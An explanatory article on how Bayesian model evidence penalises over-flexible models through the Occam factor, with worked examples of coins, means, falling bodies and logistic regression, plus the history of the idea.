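# How Bayesian model evidence penalises over-flexible models, and how to read Bayes factors on the Jeffreys scale

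## What model evidence is and how it compares two models

In Bayesian statistics, model evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the observed data under a model, averaged over the possible values of the model's parameters. It is mainly used to compare models. Dividing one model's evidence by another's gives the Bayes factor, the number by which the data should multiply a person's odds between the two.

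The averaging penalises flexibility without a separate penalty for complexity. If most of the parameter values a model allows fit the data badly, the average is low even when one setting fits very well. The Occam factor, the evidence divided by the best fit the model can reach, measures the size of that penalty. People who report a Bayes factor often put it into words with the Jeffreys scale, devised by the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. Its grades run from "barely worth a mention" to "decisive", with boundaries at half-powers of ten. Both the penalty and the grades can mislead, and statisticians disagree about how much to trust either.

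### Why the best fit cannot choose

Suppose someone drops a ball and records how far it has fallen at ten different times. Elementary physics gives the distance as $s = ut + \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $u$ is the starting speed and $g$ is the acceleration. Because of measurement error, this formula's curve narrowly misses most of the points. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) compares the formula with a polynomial of degree nine, which passes through all ten points exactly. Some polynomial of degree nine or lower passes through any ten points taken at different times, so the perfect fit is no reason to trust the polynomial's prediction for an eleventh.

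The same thing happens whenever two models are nested, meaning that the simpler model is the richer one with some parameters fixed. Here the physical law is the degree-nine polynomial with eight of its ten coefficients fixed at zero. The richer model can produce any curve the simpler one can, by setting the extra parameters to those fixed values. Its best fit is therefore always at least as good, and usually a little better, because the extra parameters can fit the noise. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, concludes that choosing by best fit leads inevitably to models with too many parameters, which do poorly on new data.

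### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Suppose someone tosses a coin $n$ times, counts $k$ heads, and wants to know whether the coin is fair. The fair-coin model fixes the chance of heads on each toss, $\theta$, at one half and has no free parameter. The unknown-bias model lets $\theta$ lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the fair-coin model is nested in it.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data at one particular setting of the parameters. For the coin it is

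$$P(k \mid \theta) = \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$, also written $C(n,k)$, counts the orders in which $k$ heads can fall among $n$ tosses. With 15 heads in 20 tosses the likelihood is 0.0148 at $\theta = 0.5$ and 0.2023 at $\theta = 0.75$, which is the highest it gets. These are probabilities of the data and not of $\theta$, and nothing makes them add up to one as $\theta$ varies.

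The prior is the probability distribution over the parameters $\theta$ before taking the data into account. For the unknown-bias coin, the usual choice is the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 alike. MacKay counts the prior as part of the model, along with the formula for the data. "The coin has some bias" becomes a model in this sense only when someone states how plausible each bias is, and a different prior makes a different model.

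The posterior is the distribution over the parameters after the data. Bayes' theorem, a direct consequence of the definition of conditional probability, connects it to the prior:

$$\text{posterior} = \frac{\text{likelihood} \times \text{prior}}{\text{evidence}}.$$

Values of $\theta$ that made the data probable gain weight, and the others lose it. After 15 heads in 20 tosses, the uniform prior becomes a posterior that peaks at 0.75. The denominator of Bayes' theorem is the same for every value of $\theta$, so here it only scales the result to make the total probability one. MacKay remarks that people who only want to fit a single model commonly ignore it, but it is the quantity used to compare models.

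### The evidence as an average and as a prediction

For a model $M$ with parameters $\theta$ and data $D$, the model evidence is

$$P(D \mid M) = \int P(D \mid \theta, M)\; p(\theta \mid M)\; d\theta,$$

the likelihood times the prior, added up over all parameter values. A cut-down case shows what the integral does. Let a coin have one of only three biases, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, each with prior probability one third. For 15 heads in 20 the three likelihoods are about 0.000003, 0.0148 and 0.2023, and the evidence is their plain average, 0.0724. The integral does the same for a continuous range of values, with the prior supplying the weights.

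The evidence can be read as a model's average fit over its prior. *Marginal likelihoods in phylogenetics* (2018), a review for biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees, defines it this way and contrasts it with the maximum likelihood, which measures only the fit at the best parameter values. *Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a work on particle physics data, points out that the evidence falls if the prior is widened to include regions where the likelihood is very small. This widening doesn't change the best fit.

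The evidence can also be read as a prediction. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) defines it as the probability of generating the data set when one samples the parameters at random from the prior. To estimate it for the coin, one could draw a bias from the prior, toss a simulated coin with that bias 20 times, record the number of heads, and repeat this many times. The share of runs with exactly 15 heads approaches the evidence for 15 heads. The simulation never uses the real data to choose a bias, and in this sense the evidence is the probability that the model assigned to the data in advance.

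This second reading makes the penalty easier to see, because the probabilities a model assigns to all possible data sets before the experiment must sum to one. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which presents a Python package for Bayesian inference, describes the consequence as trading sharpness for dispersion, because a complex model can generate a broader range of data but has to spread the same total probability over all of it. A simple model concentrates its probability on a few outcomes, so it has the higher evidence if one of them occurs but can have much lower evidence than the complex model otherwise.

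### From evidence to odds

The Bayes factor for model $M_1$ over model $M_0$ is the ratio of their evidences,

$$B_{10} = \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_0)}.$$

A Bayes factor above 1 favours the model in the numerator, and one below 1 favours the model in the denominator. Swapping the models turns the number into its reciprocal, so readers need to know which model is in the numerator to interpret it. With $M_1$ in the numerator, a value of 5 means that the data are five times as probable under $M_1$ as under $M_0$. The relative probability of the models also depends on how probable each was before the data were seen, so $M_1$ is not necessarily five times as probable as $M_0$.

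Applying Bayes' theorem to whole models, the probability of $M_1$ after the data is $P(D \mid M_1)\,P(M_1)/P(D)$, and likewise for $M_0$. Dividing one by the other cancels $P(D)$ and leaves

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_0 \mid D)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_0)} \times \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_0)},$$

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor. Prior odds are how probable one model is relative to the other before the data, posterior odds the same thing afterwards. Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys derived this form of the theorem in 1921, according to Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*.

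*Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*, which compares psychological theories of choice, notes that people who disagree about the prior odds can still use the same Bayes factor, provided they agree on how to specify the models. Each person multiplies it by their own prior odds. When there is no reason to favour either model, the usual choice is even prior odds. Jeffreys (1935), in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, called this the formal way of saying that we do not know which hypothesis is true.

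When the prior odds are even, the Bayes factor equals the posterior odds, so the two are easy to confuse. Campbell and Gustafson (2022), in *Bayes factors and posterior estimation*, point out that anyone who declares $M_1$ the likelier model as soon as the Bayes factor in its favour passes 1 has assumed even prior odds, even if they don't say so. Someone who waits until it passes 9 has assumed prior odds of 9 to 1 against $M_1$.

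### A fair coin against an unknown bias

The fair-coin model fixes the probability of heads at one half, so its evidence is the likelihood at that value, $C(n,k)/2^n$, with no averaging needed.

The unknown-bias model requires the integral

$$\int_0^1 \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The answer does not depend on $k$. We can show this without calculus by drawing $n+1$ numbers at random between 0 and 1. The first is the bias $\theta$, and each of the others counts as a head if it falls below $\theta$, which happens with probability $\theta$. The first number is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so the $n+1$ possible counts of heads, from 0 to $n$, are equally likely.

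Dividing gives the Bayes factor for the fair coin over the unknown bias:

$$B = \frac{(n+1)\,C(n,k)}{2^n}.$$

With 10 heads in 20 tosses, this ratio is $21 \times 184{,}756 / 1{,}048{,}576 = 3.70$, in favour of the fair coin. With 15 heads, it is $21 \times 15{,}504 / 1{,}048{,}576 = 0.31$, and its inverse is 3.22 in favour of the unknown bias. The table also includes the 13-head case and, for comparison, the unknown-bias model's best fit, at $\theta = k/n$.

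| Heads in 20 tosses | Evidence, fair coin | Evidence, unknown bias | Best fit, unknown bias | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1762 | 0.0476 | 0.1762 | 3.70 for the fair coin |
| 13 | 0.0739 | 0.0476 | 0.1844 | 1.55 for the fair coin |
| 15 | 0.0148 | 0.0476 | 0.2023 | 3.22 for the unknown bias |

For the fair coin, evidence and best fit are the same number, so the first and third columns of figures compare the two models on best fit. The unknown-bias model always fits at least as well, so no result could favour the fair coin on this measure. The models tie at 10 heads, where the unknown-bias model's best setting is the fair coin itself, and the unknown-bias model is ahead at 13 and 15. At 13 heads its best setting fits two and a half times as well, but the evidence favours the fair coin. Most of the biases the unknown-bias model allowed beforehand fit 13 heads poorly, which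 pulls its average fit, which is its evidence, below the fair coin's. At 15 heads its best setting fits nearly 14 times as well, but averaging reduces that advantage to a factor of 3.22.

Jeffreys gives a reason for this discount in *Theory Of Probability*. A hypothesis with a free parameter indicates only a range of possible values, and anyone who picks the best-fitting value must allow for having selected it. The discount does not depend on a prior preference for simple models. MacKay stresses that it appears even when the two models start with equal probability, and the figures in the table do not involve the prior odds.

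For a single toss, the formula gives $2 \times 1/2 = 1$ whichever way the coin lands, so one toss cannot favour either model. For 250 tosses, *Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* (2017) finds that the evidence favours the fair coin if the number of heads is between about 107 and 143.

The final odds between two models depend on the prior odds as well as the Bayes factor. After 15 heads in 20 tosses, a person who began at even odds has odds of 3.22 to 1 for the unknown bias, a probability of 0.76. A person who began at 9 to 1 for the fair coin, perhaps because most coins in circulation are close to fair, divides 9 by 3.22 and has odds of 2.8 to 1 for the fair coin, a probability of 0.74. They favour different models although they agree on the Bayes factor. Both probabilities also assume that one of the two models is true. A coin controlled by a skilled tosser fits neither, and the calculation would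 not reveal this.

Campbell and Gustafson give an example in which the evidence and the posterior seem to disagree. With 60 heads in 100 tosses, the evidence is 0.0108 for the fair coin and 0.0099 for the unknown bias, a Bayes factor of about 1.1 that very slightly favours the fair coin. (Their paper labels the general formula as the opposite ratio, but these two figures confirm that the fair coin belongs on top.) Yet under the unknown-bias model, the central 95 per cent of the posterior for $\theta$ runs from 0.502 to 0.691, which excludes one half. Campbell and Gustafson attribute the disagreement to different prior assumptions. The range assumes that the unknown-bias model is certainly true, which amounts to giving the fair coin a prior probability of zero, while the conclusion in favour of the fair coin assumes even prior odds. When they use even odds throughout and let both models contribute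 to the posterior for $\theta$, the range becomes 0.500 to 0.676, which includes one half.

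## Computing the evidence and separating fit from penalty

With 15 heads in 20 tosses, the unknown-bias coin has an Occam factor $W$ of $0.0476/0.2023 = 0.235$, so averaging over the prior costs the model a factor of about 4.2. For any model,

$$P(D \mid M) = L_{\max} \times W,$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the highest likelihood the model reaches at any parameter setting. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so $W$ is never above 1. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020), a review of methods, describes it as a measure of how far the prior and the likelihood overlap. The fair-coin model has nothing to average over, and its Occam factor is exactly 1.

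When two models fit equally well, their evidence differs only through their Occam factors. MacKay gives the number sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 as an example. One model starts from a whole number and adds the same whole number at each step. The other computes each number from the previous one, $x$, as $cx^3 + dx^2 + e$, where $c$, $d$ and $e$ are fractions. Both reproduce the sequence exactly, the second with $c = -1/11$, $d = 9/11$ and $e = 23/11$, so each has a best-fit likelihood of 1.

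MacKay lets the starting number and the added number take any whole value from −50 to 50. Only one of the $101 \times 101$ combinations produces the observed sequence, so the evidence for the addition rule is about 0.0001. For the cubic rule, he allows fractional coefficients with numerators from −50 to 50 and denominators from 1 to 50. Its evidence is $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$, which gives a Bayes factor of about forty million in favour of addition. MacKay concedes that this figure depends on the ranges he picked, but maintains that the direction of the effect does not, because the cubic rule can generate many more sequences.

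### The width of the posterior over the width of the prior

Continuous parameters rule out counting, but a rearrangement of Bayes' theorem does the same work. Solving it for the evidence gives

$$P(D \mid M) = P(D \mid \theta, M) \times \frac{p(\theta \mid M)}{p(\theta \mid D, M)},$$

or likelihood times prior density over posterior density. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, start from this identity, which holds at every value of $\theta$ where the posterior is not zero. Any convenient value will therefore do, and the natural choice is the peak of the posterior, $\theta^*$. If the prior is wide, this is almost the same as the best-fitting value.

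At the peak, the two densities turn into widths. The total probability under any density is 1, so a narrow distribution has to be tall and a wide one low. A uniform prior over an interval of length $\Delta_0$ has density $1/\Delta_0$ everywhere. A posterior with a single peak of effective width $\Delta$ has density of about $1/\Delta$ at the top. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{evidence} \approx \text{best-fit likelihood} \times \frac{\Delta}{\Delta_0}.$$

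The Occam factor is roughly the posterior width divided by the prior width. MacKay reaches the same result by approximating the area under the curve of likelihood times prior as its peak height times its width. For a normal posterior with standard deviation $\sigma$, this width is $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma$, or about $2.5\sigma$, because the density has area 1 and peak height $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$.

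We can check this approximation on the coin. The bell curve that matches the posterior's peak at 0.75 has standard deviation $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/20} = 0.097$, so its effective width is 0.243. The prior has width 1, so the approximate Occam factor is 0.243, compared with an exact value of 0.235.

MacKay suggests thinking of such a model as a set of distinguishable submodels, only one of which remains consistent with the data. The Occam factor is one over the number of submodels. Twenty tosses are enough to distinguish only about four biases between 0 and 1, so the penalty for leaving the bias free is about four. The evidence penalises fine-tuning for the same reason. A model that fits only when its parameter takes a very precise value has a tiny $\Delta$, so its one remaining submodel is one of a great many.

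For a model with $k$ parameters, MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, gives the formula

$$P(D \mid M) \approx P(D \mid \theta^*, M) \times p(\theta^* \mid M)\,(2\pi)^{k/2}\,(\det A)^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the vector of parameter values at the posterior's peak. The first factor is the fit there, and everything after the multiplication sign is the Occam factor. The prior density $p(\theta^* \mid M)$ is small if the prior is spread thinly or if the peak lies in the prior's tail. The matrix $A$ holds the second derivatives of minus the log posterior at the peak, and it measures how steeply the posterior falls away in each direction. Its inverse is the posterior's covariance matrix, which contains the error bars. The volume of parameter space that the posterior occupies is $(2\pi)^{k/2}(\det A)^{-1/2}$. With one parameter, $A$ is $1/\sigma^2$ and the volume becomes the width $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma$.

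If the parameters are independent, the volume ratio is a product of width ratios. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) concludes that the Occam factor then shrinks as a power of the number of parameters. For example, if the data narrow each of three parameters to a tenth of its prior range, the Occam factor is 1/1,000.

With a Gaussian prior the formula splits further. Yoko and Polifke (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Flame Impulse Responses*, write the logarithm of the Occam factor as

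$$\ln W \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta^*-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta^*-\mu) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det \Sigma_0}{\det \Sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the prior's mean and covariance and $\Sigma$ is the posterior's covariance. The first term grows with the distance between the fitted values and the values expected beforehand. The second grows with the factor by which the data shrink the volume. Yoko and Polifke use the result to decide how many pulses describe the way a burner flame responds to a disturbance in the air flow. Each pulse adds three parameters: a size, a delay and a width. They compared models with one to five pulses on data from a simulated burner, and the evidence was highest for three. An earlier study of the same burner had settled on three by inspection.

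MacKay's formula is exact when the posterior is exactly Gaussian, as it is for the linear models in his 1992 paper, and he expects it to become more accurate in other models as data accumulate. It needs a correction when relabelling the parameters gives several equally good peaks, because the calculation covers only one of them. Rougier and Priebe argue that such approximations can perform poorly, especially in models with very many parameters, and that MacKay's version therefore does not establish that the evidence is always a fit term minus a complexity term. They instead keep the exact ratio of posterior density to prior density at the peak and call its logarithm the model's "flexibility". The log evidence is then exactly the log likelihood at the peak minus the flexibility.

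### What each parameter costs

Because of the width ratio, the penalty for a parameter depends on how much the data narrow it. MacKay illustrates this with a picture of a tree trunk with part of a box visible on either side. The two visible parts have the same height and colour. There may be one box behind the trunk or two, and both explanations can reproduce the picture perfectly.

In MacKay's rough calculation, a box has 20 possible heights, 20 widths, 20 positions and 16 colours. The two-box model needs a second set of these four parameters, plus a parameter for which box stands in front. The second box's height must match the first, which lowers the two-box model's evidence relative to the one-box model's by a factor of 20. Its colour must match too, which lowers it by a factor of 16. Each box must also have one edge hidden by the trunk or by the other box. About half of the available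 values achieve that, so each hidden edge lowers the evidence by only a factor of 2. Either box can stand in front without changing the picture, so that parameter adds no penalty. The product is $20 \times 16 \times 2 \times 2 = 1{,}280$, or roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour of one box.

This example illustrates a general rule that the evidence does not penalise a parameter if the likelihood does not depend on it. Averaging the likelihood over such a parameter leaves it unchanged, however wide the prior. The posterior is as wide as the prior, so the ratio of their widths is 1. Hergt, Handley and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio $r$ and neutrino masses $m_\nu$*, say that experts know this but that it is widely unappreciated. Counting parameters to judge complexity, as the BIC (a rough approximation to the evidence) does, penalises parameters that the evidence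 does not.

Hergt, Henrot-Versillé and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification*, use an example from cosmology to defend the rule that unconstrained parameters carry no penalty. The afterglow of the Big Bang tightly constrains some parameters of the standard cosmological model that supernovae cannot constrain at all. If unconstrained parameters were penalised, the supernova data would count against the model just for containing them. Data sets would then appear to disagree about the model when some of them had no bearing on part of it.

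Removing a parameter that does nothing does not raise the evidence, although most people would call the model without it simpler.

### Testing whether a mean is zero

The balance between fit and penalty is easiest to follow in a problem with an exact answer. Suppose $n = 100$ measurements of a quantity, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, have an average $\bar{x}$ of 0.2. The standard error of the average is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so the average is two standard errors from zero, which is just enough to reject a true mean of zero at the usual 5 per cent level.

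The zero-mean model $M_0$ fixes the mean at zero. The free-mean model $M_1$ gives it a normal prior, centred on zero, with standard deviation $\tau$. All that the measurements reveal about the mean is in their average, so it is enough to compare how well the two models predicted $\bar{x}$. Under $M_0$ the average is normal around zero with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Under $M_1$ the uncertainty about the mean comes on top, and the variance is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Dividing the first density by the second gives the Bayes factor for the zero-mean model over the free-mean model:

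$$B_{01} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + n\tau^2}\right),$$

where $z = \bar{x}\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ is the distance from zero in standard errors, here 2. It is the one-parameter case of a result that Rougier and Priebe give for all linear models with Gaussian noise.

The square root factor is exactly the prior standard deviation of the mean divided by its posterior standard deviation, and it favours $M_0$. The exponential factor reflects the fit and favours $M_1$. Moving the mean from zero to 0.2 multiplies the likelihood by $e^{z^2/2} = e^2$, or about 7.4, whatever the prior.

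| Prior standard deviation $\tau$ | Gain in best fit from freeing the mean | Occam factor of the free-mean model | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.26 | 1.9 for the free mean |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.098 | 1.39 for the zero mean |
| 10 | 7.4 | 0.010 | 13.5 for the zero mean |

With $\tau = 1$, the free-mean model gains a factor of 7.4 in fit but loses a factor of about 10 to the penalty, so the evidence slightly favours the zero-mean model. With $\tau = 10$, the prior makes means such as 5 or −12 quite plausible, but the data exclude nearly all of that range, and the penalty rises to a factor of 100. Each further tenfold widening of the prior multiplies the Bayes factor for the zero-mean model by about ten, even though the estimate and its error bar hardly change. Taking more measurements has the same effect if the estimate stays two standard errors from zero, because $n$ and $\tau^2$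 enter the formula only as a product.

A result that is significant in a conventional test can thus favour the value that the test rejects. Whether it does depends on $\tau$, so anyone who reports the Bayes factor has to state and justify the $\tau$ they used.

In some problems the science suggests a width for the prior. In *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, Jefferys and Berger (1992) work through a 1920s dispute about Mercury's orbit (William Jefferys, an astronomer, is not Harold Jeffreys). The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts forward over time, and Newton's theory left about 40 arc-seconds per century of that motion unexplained. Einstein's general relativity predicts 42.9 arc-seconds with no adjustable parameters. Several repairs to Newton's theory, such as an unseen planet or a slightly different law of gravity, contain a quantity that can be tuned to match almost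 any value. Jefferys and Berger describe the predictions of such a "fudged" theory by a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 50 arc-seconds per century.

The measured value was 41.6 arc-seconds. The fudged theory can match it exactly, while Einstein's prediction is off by 1.3. If the measurement error is 2 arc-seconds, the value that reproduces Jefferys and Berger's result, the fudged theory's best-fit likelihood is about 1.2 times that of Einstein's theory, but the evidence favours Einstein's theory by 28.6 to 1.

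### Fit minus what the model had to learn

The Occam factor compares prior and posterior at a single point. There is also an exact version that uses the whole of both distributions, and it follows from the same rearrangement of Bayes' theorem. In logarithms,

$$\ln P(D \mid M) = \ln P(D \mid \theta, M) - \ln\frac{p(\theta \mid D, M)}{p(\theta \mid M)}.$$

The left side does not involve $\theta$. Averaging both sides over the posterior therefore leaves it unchanged and gives

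$$\ln P(D \mid M) = \big\langle \ln P(D \mid \theta, M) \big\rangle_{\text{posterior}} - D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int p(\theta \mid D, M)\,\ln\frac{p(\theta \mid D, M)}{p(\theta \mid M)}\,d\theta.$$

The first term is the log likelihood averaged over the posterior distribution. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The identity does not require normal distributions or large samples.

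Fowlie and Herrera (2024), in *Precise interpretations of traditional fine-tuning measures*, interpret the divergence as the amount of information the data supply about the parameters. They consider a parameter with a uniform prior from 0 to 1 and a measurement of $1/2 \pm 1/128$. If the error marks hard limits, the measurement narrows the possible range 64-fold, so the divergence is $\ln 64$, or about 4.2, equivalent to the information in six yes-or-no answers.

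The log evidence equals the log-likelihood averaged over the posterior, which measures fit, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, which measures how much the data changed the prior. If two models fit equally well, the one whose prior was closer to its posterior has the higher evidence. Hergt, Handley and colleagues argue that this divergence is the mathematical form of the Occam penalty. They found the equation mentioned in passing in earlier work, but believe they were the first to connect it explicitly with the trade-off between fit and complexity. The equation also confirms that parameters the data don't constrain are not penalised, because they add nothing to the divergence.

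In the normal-mean example with $\tau = 1$, the average log likelihood is 0.50 below its maximum and the divergence is 1.83. These sum to 2.33, and $e^{-2.33}$ is the Occam factor of 0.098 in the table. At $\tau = 10$ the average log likelihood is still 0.50 below its maximum, but the divergence rises to 4.11.

That loss of 0.50 is typical. *Non-Gaussian Likelihoods for Type Ia Supernovae Cosmology* (2023) uses the approximation that the posterior average of the log likelihood is below its maximum by one half per parameter, which is very accurate for a bell-shaped likelihood and a wide prior. This half is part of the penalty in the Occam factor version but part of the fit in the Kullback-Leibler version. Fowlie points out that one can average the identity over any distribution of parameter values, and each choice divides the evidence differently into fit and penalty. Two papers can therefore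 correctly report different penalties for the same model and data, but their totals must agree because the evidence does not depend on how it is divided.

Many methods of choosing a model subtract a complexity penalty from the log likelihood at the fitted values. Rougier and Priebe's exact division shows that any such method is equivalent to taking the log evidence and subtracting the difference between the penalty and the flexibility. They therefore think that people who prefer a penalty other than the flexibility should be ready to say which shortcoming of the evidence it corrects, though they accept that in some applications there will be a good answer.

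### The penalty as a record of failed predictions

So far the penalty has come from comparing distributions over parameters. It also appears if one takes the data one measurement at a time and looks only at predictions. By the ordinary rules of probability, the evidence for four measurements $s_1$ to $s_4$ is a product:

$$P(D \mid M) = \prod_{i=1}^{4} P(s_i \mid \text{measurements before } s_i,\; M).$$

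A model's evidence is a product with one factor for each measurement. Each factor is the probability of that measurement under the model, given the earlier ones. The Bayes factor between two models is therefore the product, over all measurements, of the ratio of their probabilities for each one.

Fowlie applies this to the falling ball, comparing the quadratic law $s = ut + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ with a cubic law that adds a term $ct^3$. The values of $u$, $a$ and $c$ are all unknown, and the prior for $c$ is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50 m/s³. Both laws allow almost any value for the first measurement, and the quadratic gives the observed value 1.2 times the probability that the cubic does. For the second measurement the ratio is 2.9.

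The third measurement makes most of the difference. The first two roughly determine the quadratic law's two parameters, so it predicts the third sharply. The cubic law still has one undetermined parameter, so a wide range of curves passes close to both points and its prediction remains broad. The third measurement falls where the quadratic law predicted, and the ratio is about 18. With three points to constrain it, the cubic law also predicts the fourth measurement fairly well, so the ratio drops to about 2. The product of the four ratios is about 120 in favour of the quadratic law.

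The cubic law thus falls behind mostly while its extra parameter is still undetermined. After that it predicts nearly as well as its rival, but its poor early predictions still lower the product. MacKay uses this to distinguish the evidence from leave-one-out cross-validation, a common method that predicts each data point from all the others. Cross-validation measures only the last step, when the model has been fitted to nearly all the data, whereas the evidence includes every prediction from the start. Someone who wants to know how well a fitted model will predict new measurements may reasonably care less about the early steps.

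The early predictions come largely from the prior, so changing the prior for $c$ can remove the penalty. Fowlie finds that the Bayes factor is close to 1 when this prior's standard deviation is far below 1 m/s³. The cubic term is then so small that both laws make practically the same predictions, and four measurements cannot distinguish them. He notes that this contradicts the traditional Occam's razor, which would still favour the law with fewer terms.

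Fowlie advises asking what the extra term represents. If it represents a slow drift in the strength of gravity, we have good reason to expect it to be tiny, and the narrow prior is appropriate. If the falling object is a sheet of paper that flutters, a larger effect is plausible, and so is a wider prior. The figure of 120 therefore measures the evidence against a cubic term that could have been large, and provides very little information about one that was expected to be small.

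### How the idea developed

Harold Jeffreys had earlier used falling bodies as an example. In 1921 he and Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving simpler laws a higher prior probability, which builds the preference for simplicity into the prior. The tests in his 1939 book, *Theory of Probability*, instead penalise complexity through the Bayes factor itself, since an extra parameter has to improve the fit considerably before the Bayes factor favours it. According to Jefferys and Berger, he never explicitly called this a form of Ockham's razor, though they think he probably knew it was.

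The first explicit statement that Bayes' theorem favours simpler models is credited to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in a 1979 book review. Jaynes compared a model with an extension that added one parameter, and found that Bayes' theorem generally favoured the original if it could already accommodate the data. As Fowlie recounts, Jaynes also warned that it is easy to construct cases in which the theorem contradicts Occam's razor, and that the conclusions depend crucially on the prior information. Smith and Spiegelhalter (1980) reached the result independently while studying linear models, and said that in appropriate contexts the Bayes factor acts as "a fully automatic Occam's razor".

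Jefferys and Berger add that the penalty is not fully automatic, even though it needs no prior preference for the simpler model. The analyst must still specify how large an effect the more complex law was likely to have on the data. This means choosing $\tau$ in the normal-mean test and the prior on $c$ for the falling ball.

The physicist Stephen Gull first divided the evidence into best fit and penalty in 1988, and *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) credits him with the name "Occam factor". MacKay's 1992 paper, which attributes its framework to Gull and his colleague John Skilling, applied the method to fitting curves through noisy data. A companion paper extended it to neural networks, where choosing between simpler and more flexible models is an especially acute problem.

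## Checking whether extra parameters make a model more flexible

Not every extra parameter adds to the penalty, even though the Occam factor compares two distributions over a model's parameters. In his 1991 thesis, MacKay introduced a diagram that explains the penalty without referring to parameters. The horizontal axis covers every data set the experiment could produce. The height of a model's curve at each point is the probability the model gives to that data set, which is the model's evidence if that data set occurs.

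Each curve encloses an area of one, so a more powerful model's curve is lower and wider than a simple model's. The model whose curve is higher at the observed data has the higher evidence.

The coin models from earlier show the same pattern. Twenty tosses can give 21 counts of heads, and the unknown-bias model gives each a probability of 1/21. The fair-coin model puts 88 per cent of its probability on the seven counts from 7 to 13, compared with 33 per cent for the unknown-bias model. The fair-coin model has higher evidence than the unknown-bias model at those seven counts and lower evidence at the other fourteen.

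### The diagram computed for 512 data sets

MacKay's diagram is a sketch, and many authors have copied it as one. *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor* (Murray and Ghahramani, 2005) computes it for a problem small enough to list every data set. Each of the nine points in a three-by-three grid, with coordinates −1, 0 and 1, carries a cross or a circle, so there are $2^9 = 512$ possible data sets.

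Their uniform model has no parameters and gives every labelling a probability of 1/512. The other three models are forms of logistic regression, in which the probability of a cross at a point is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}, \qquad a = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is the point's horizontal position and $x_2$ its vertical position. The one-parameter model uses only $w_1$, the two-parameter model uses $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the three-parameter model adds the offset $w_0$, which lets the boundary between crosses and circles move away from the centre. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. To estimate the evidence, Murray and Ghahramani averaged the likelihood of each labelling over $10^8$ settings drawn from the prior. They discuss eight labellings in detail.

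| Labels (top / middle / bottom row) | Model with most evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ○○○ / ○○○ / ○○○ | Three parameters | Only the offset lets one label dominate |
| ××○ / ××○ / ××○ | One parameter | The labels depend only on horizontal position |
| ×○○ / ××○ / ××○ | One parameter, with two parameters close behind | The changed point has $x_1 = 0$, so $w_1$ has no effect on it |
| ××× / ××○ / ○○○ | Two parameters | This is the previous pattern turned by 90 degrees, which $w_1$ alone cannot produce |
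| ××× / ××× / ○○○ | Three parameters | The boundary is off centre |
| ××× / ○×× / ○○× | Three parameters | The boundary is diagonal and off centre |
| ××× / ×○× / ○○○ | Two parameters | Without an offset, the centre point is a cross or a circle with equal probability |
| ××× / ××× / ○×○ | Uniform | No straight boundary separates the labels |

In the second pattern, the two left-hand columns are crosses and the right-hand column is circles. The three-parameter model can fit this almost perfectly, with a likelihood close to 1. The one-parameter model's likelihood can never exceed 1/8, because it gives each point in the middle column a probability of one half whatever the value of $w_1$. The one-parameter model still has the most evidence of the three regressions, and the three-parameter model has the least. The one-parameter model puts most of its probability on just 16 labellings, giving each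 about 0.05, while the three-parameter model spreads its probability over many more.

### Why counting parameters fails

Among the three regressions, the one with the most parameters spreads its probability most widely, but the uniform model doesn't follow this pattern. It has the most evidence on a large share of the 512 labellings and does badly on orderly ones, like the complex model in the diagram. Murray and Ghahramani call it complex "in some sense" because it gives similar probability to many different kinds of behaviour.

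Other models with no parameters are also easy to invent. One gives probability 1/8 to each of the eight labellings in the table and zero to the rest, and it would have higher evidence than all four of the others on any of the eight. Another is a fixed list of the 512 probabilities that the three-parameter model assigns. It makes the same predictions as that model, so it always has the same evidence. Murray and Ghahramani conclude that "parameter counting has no real meaning".

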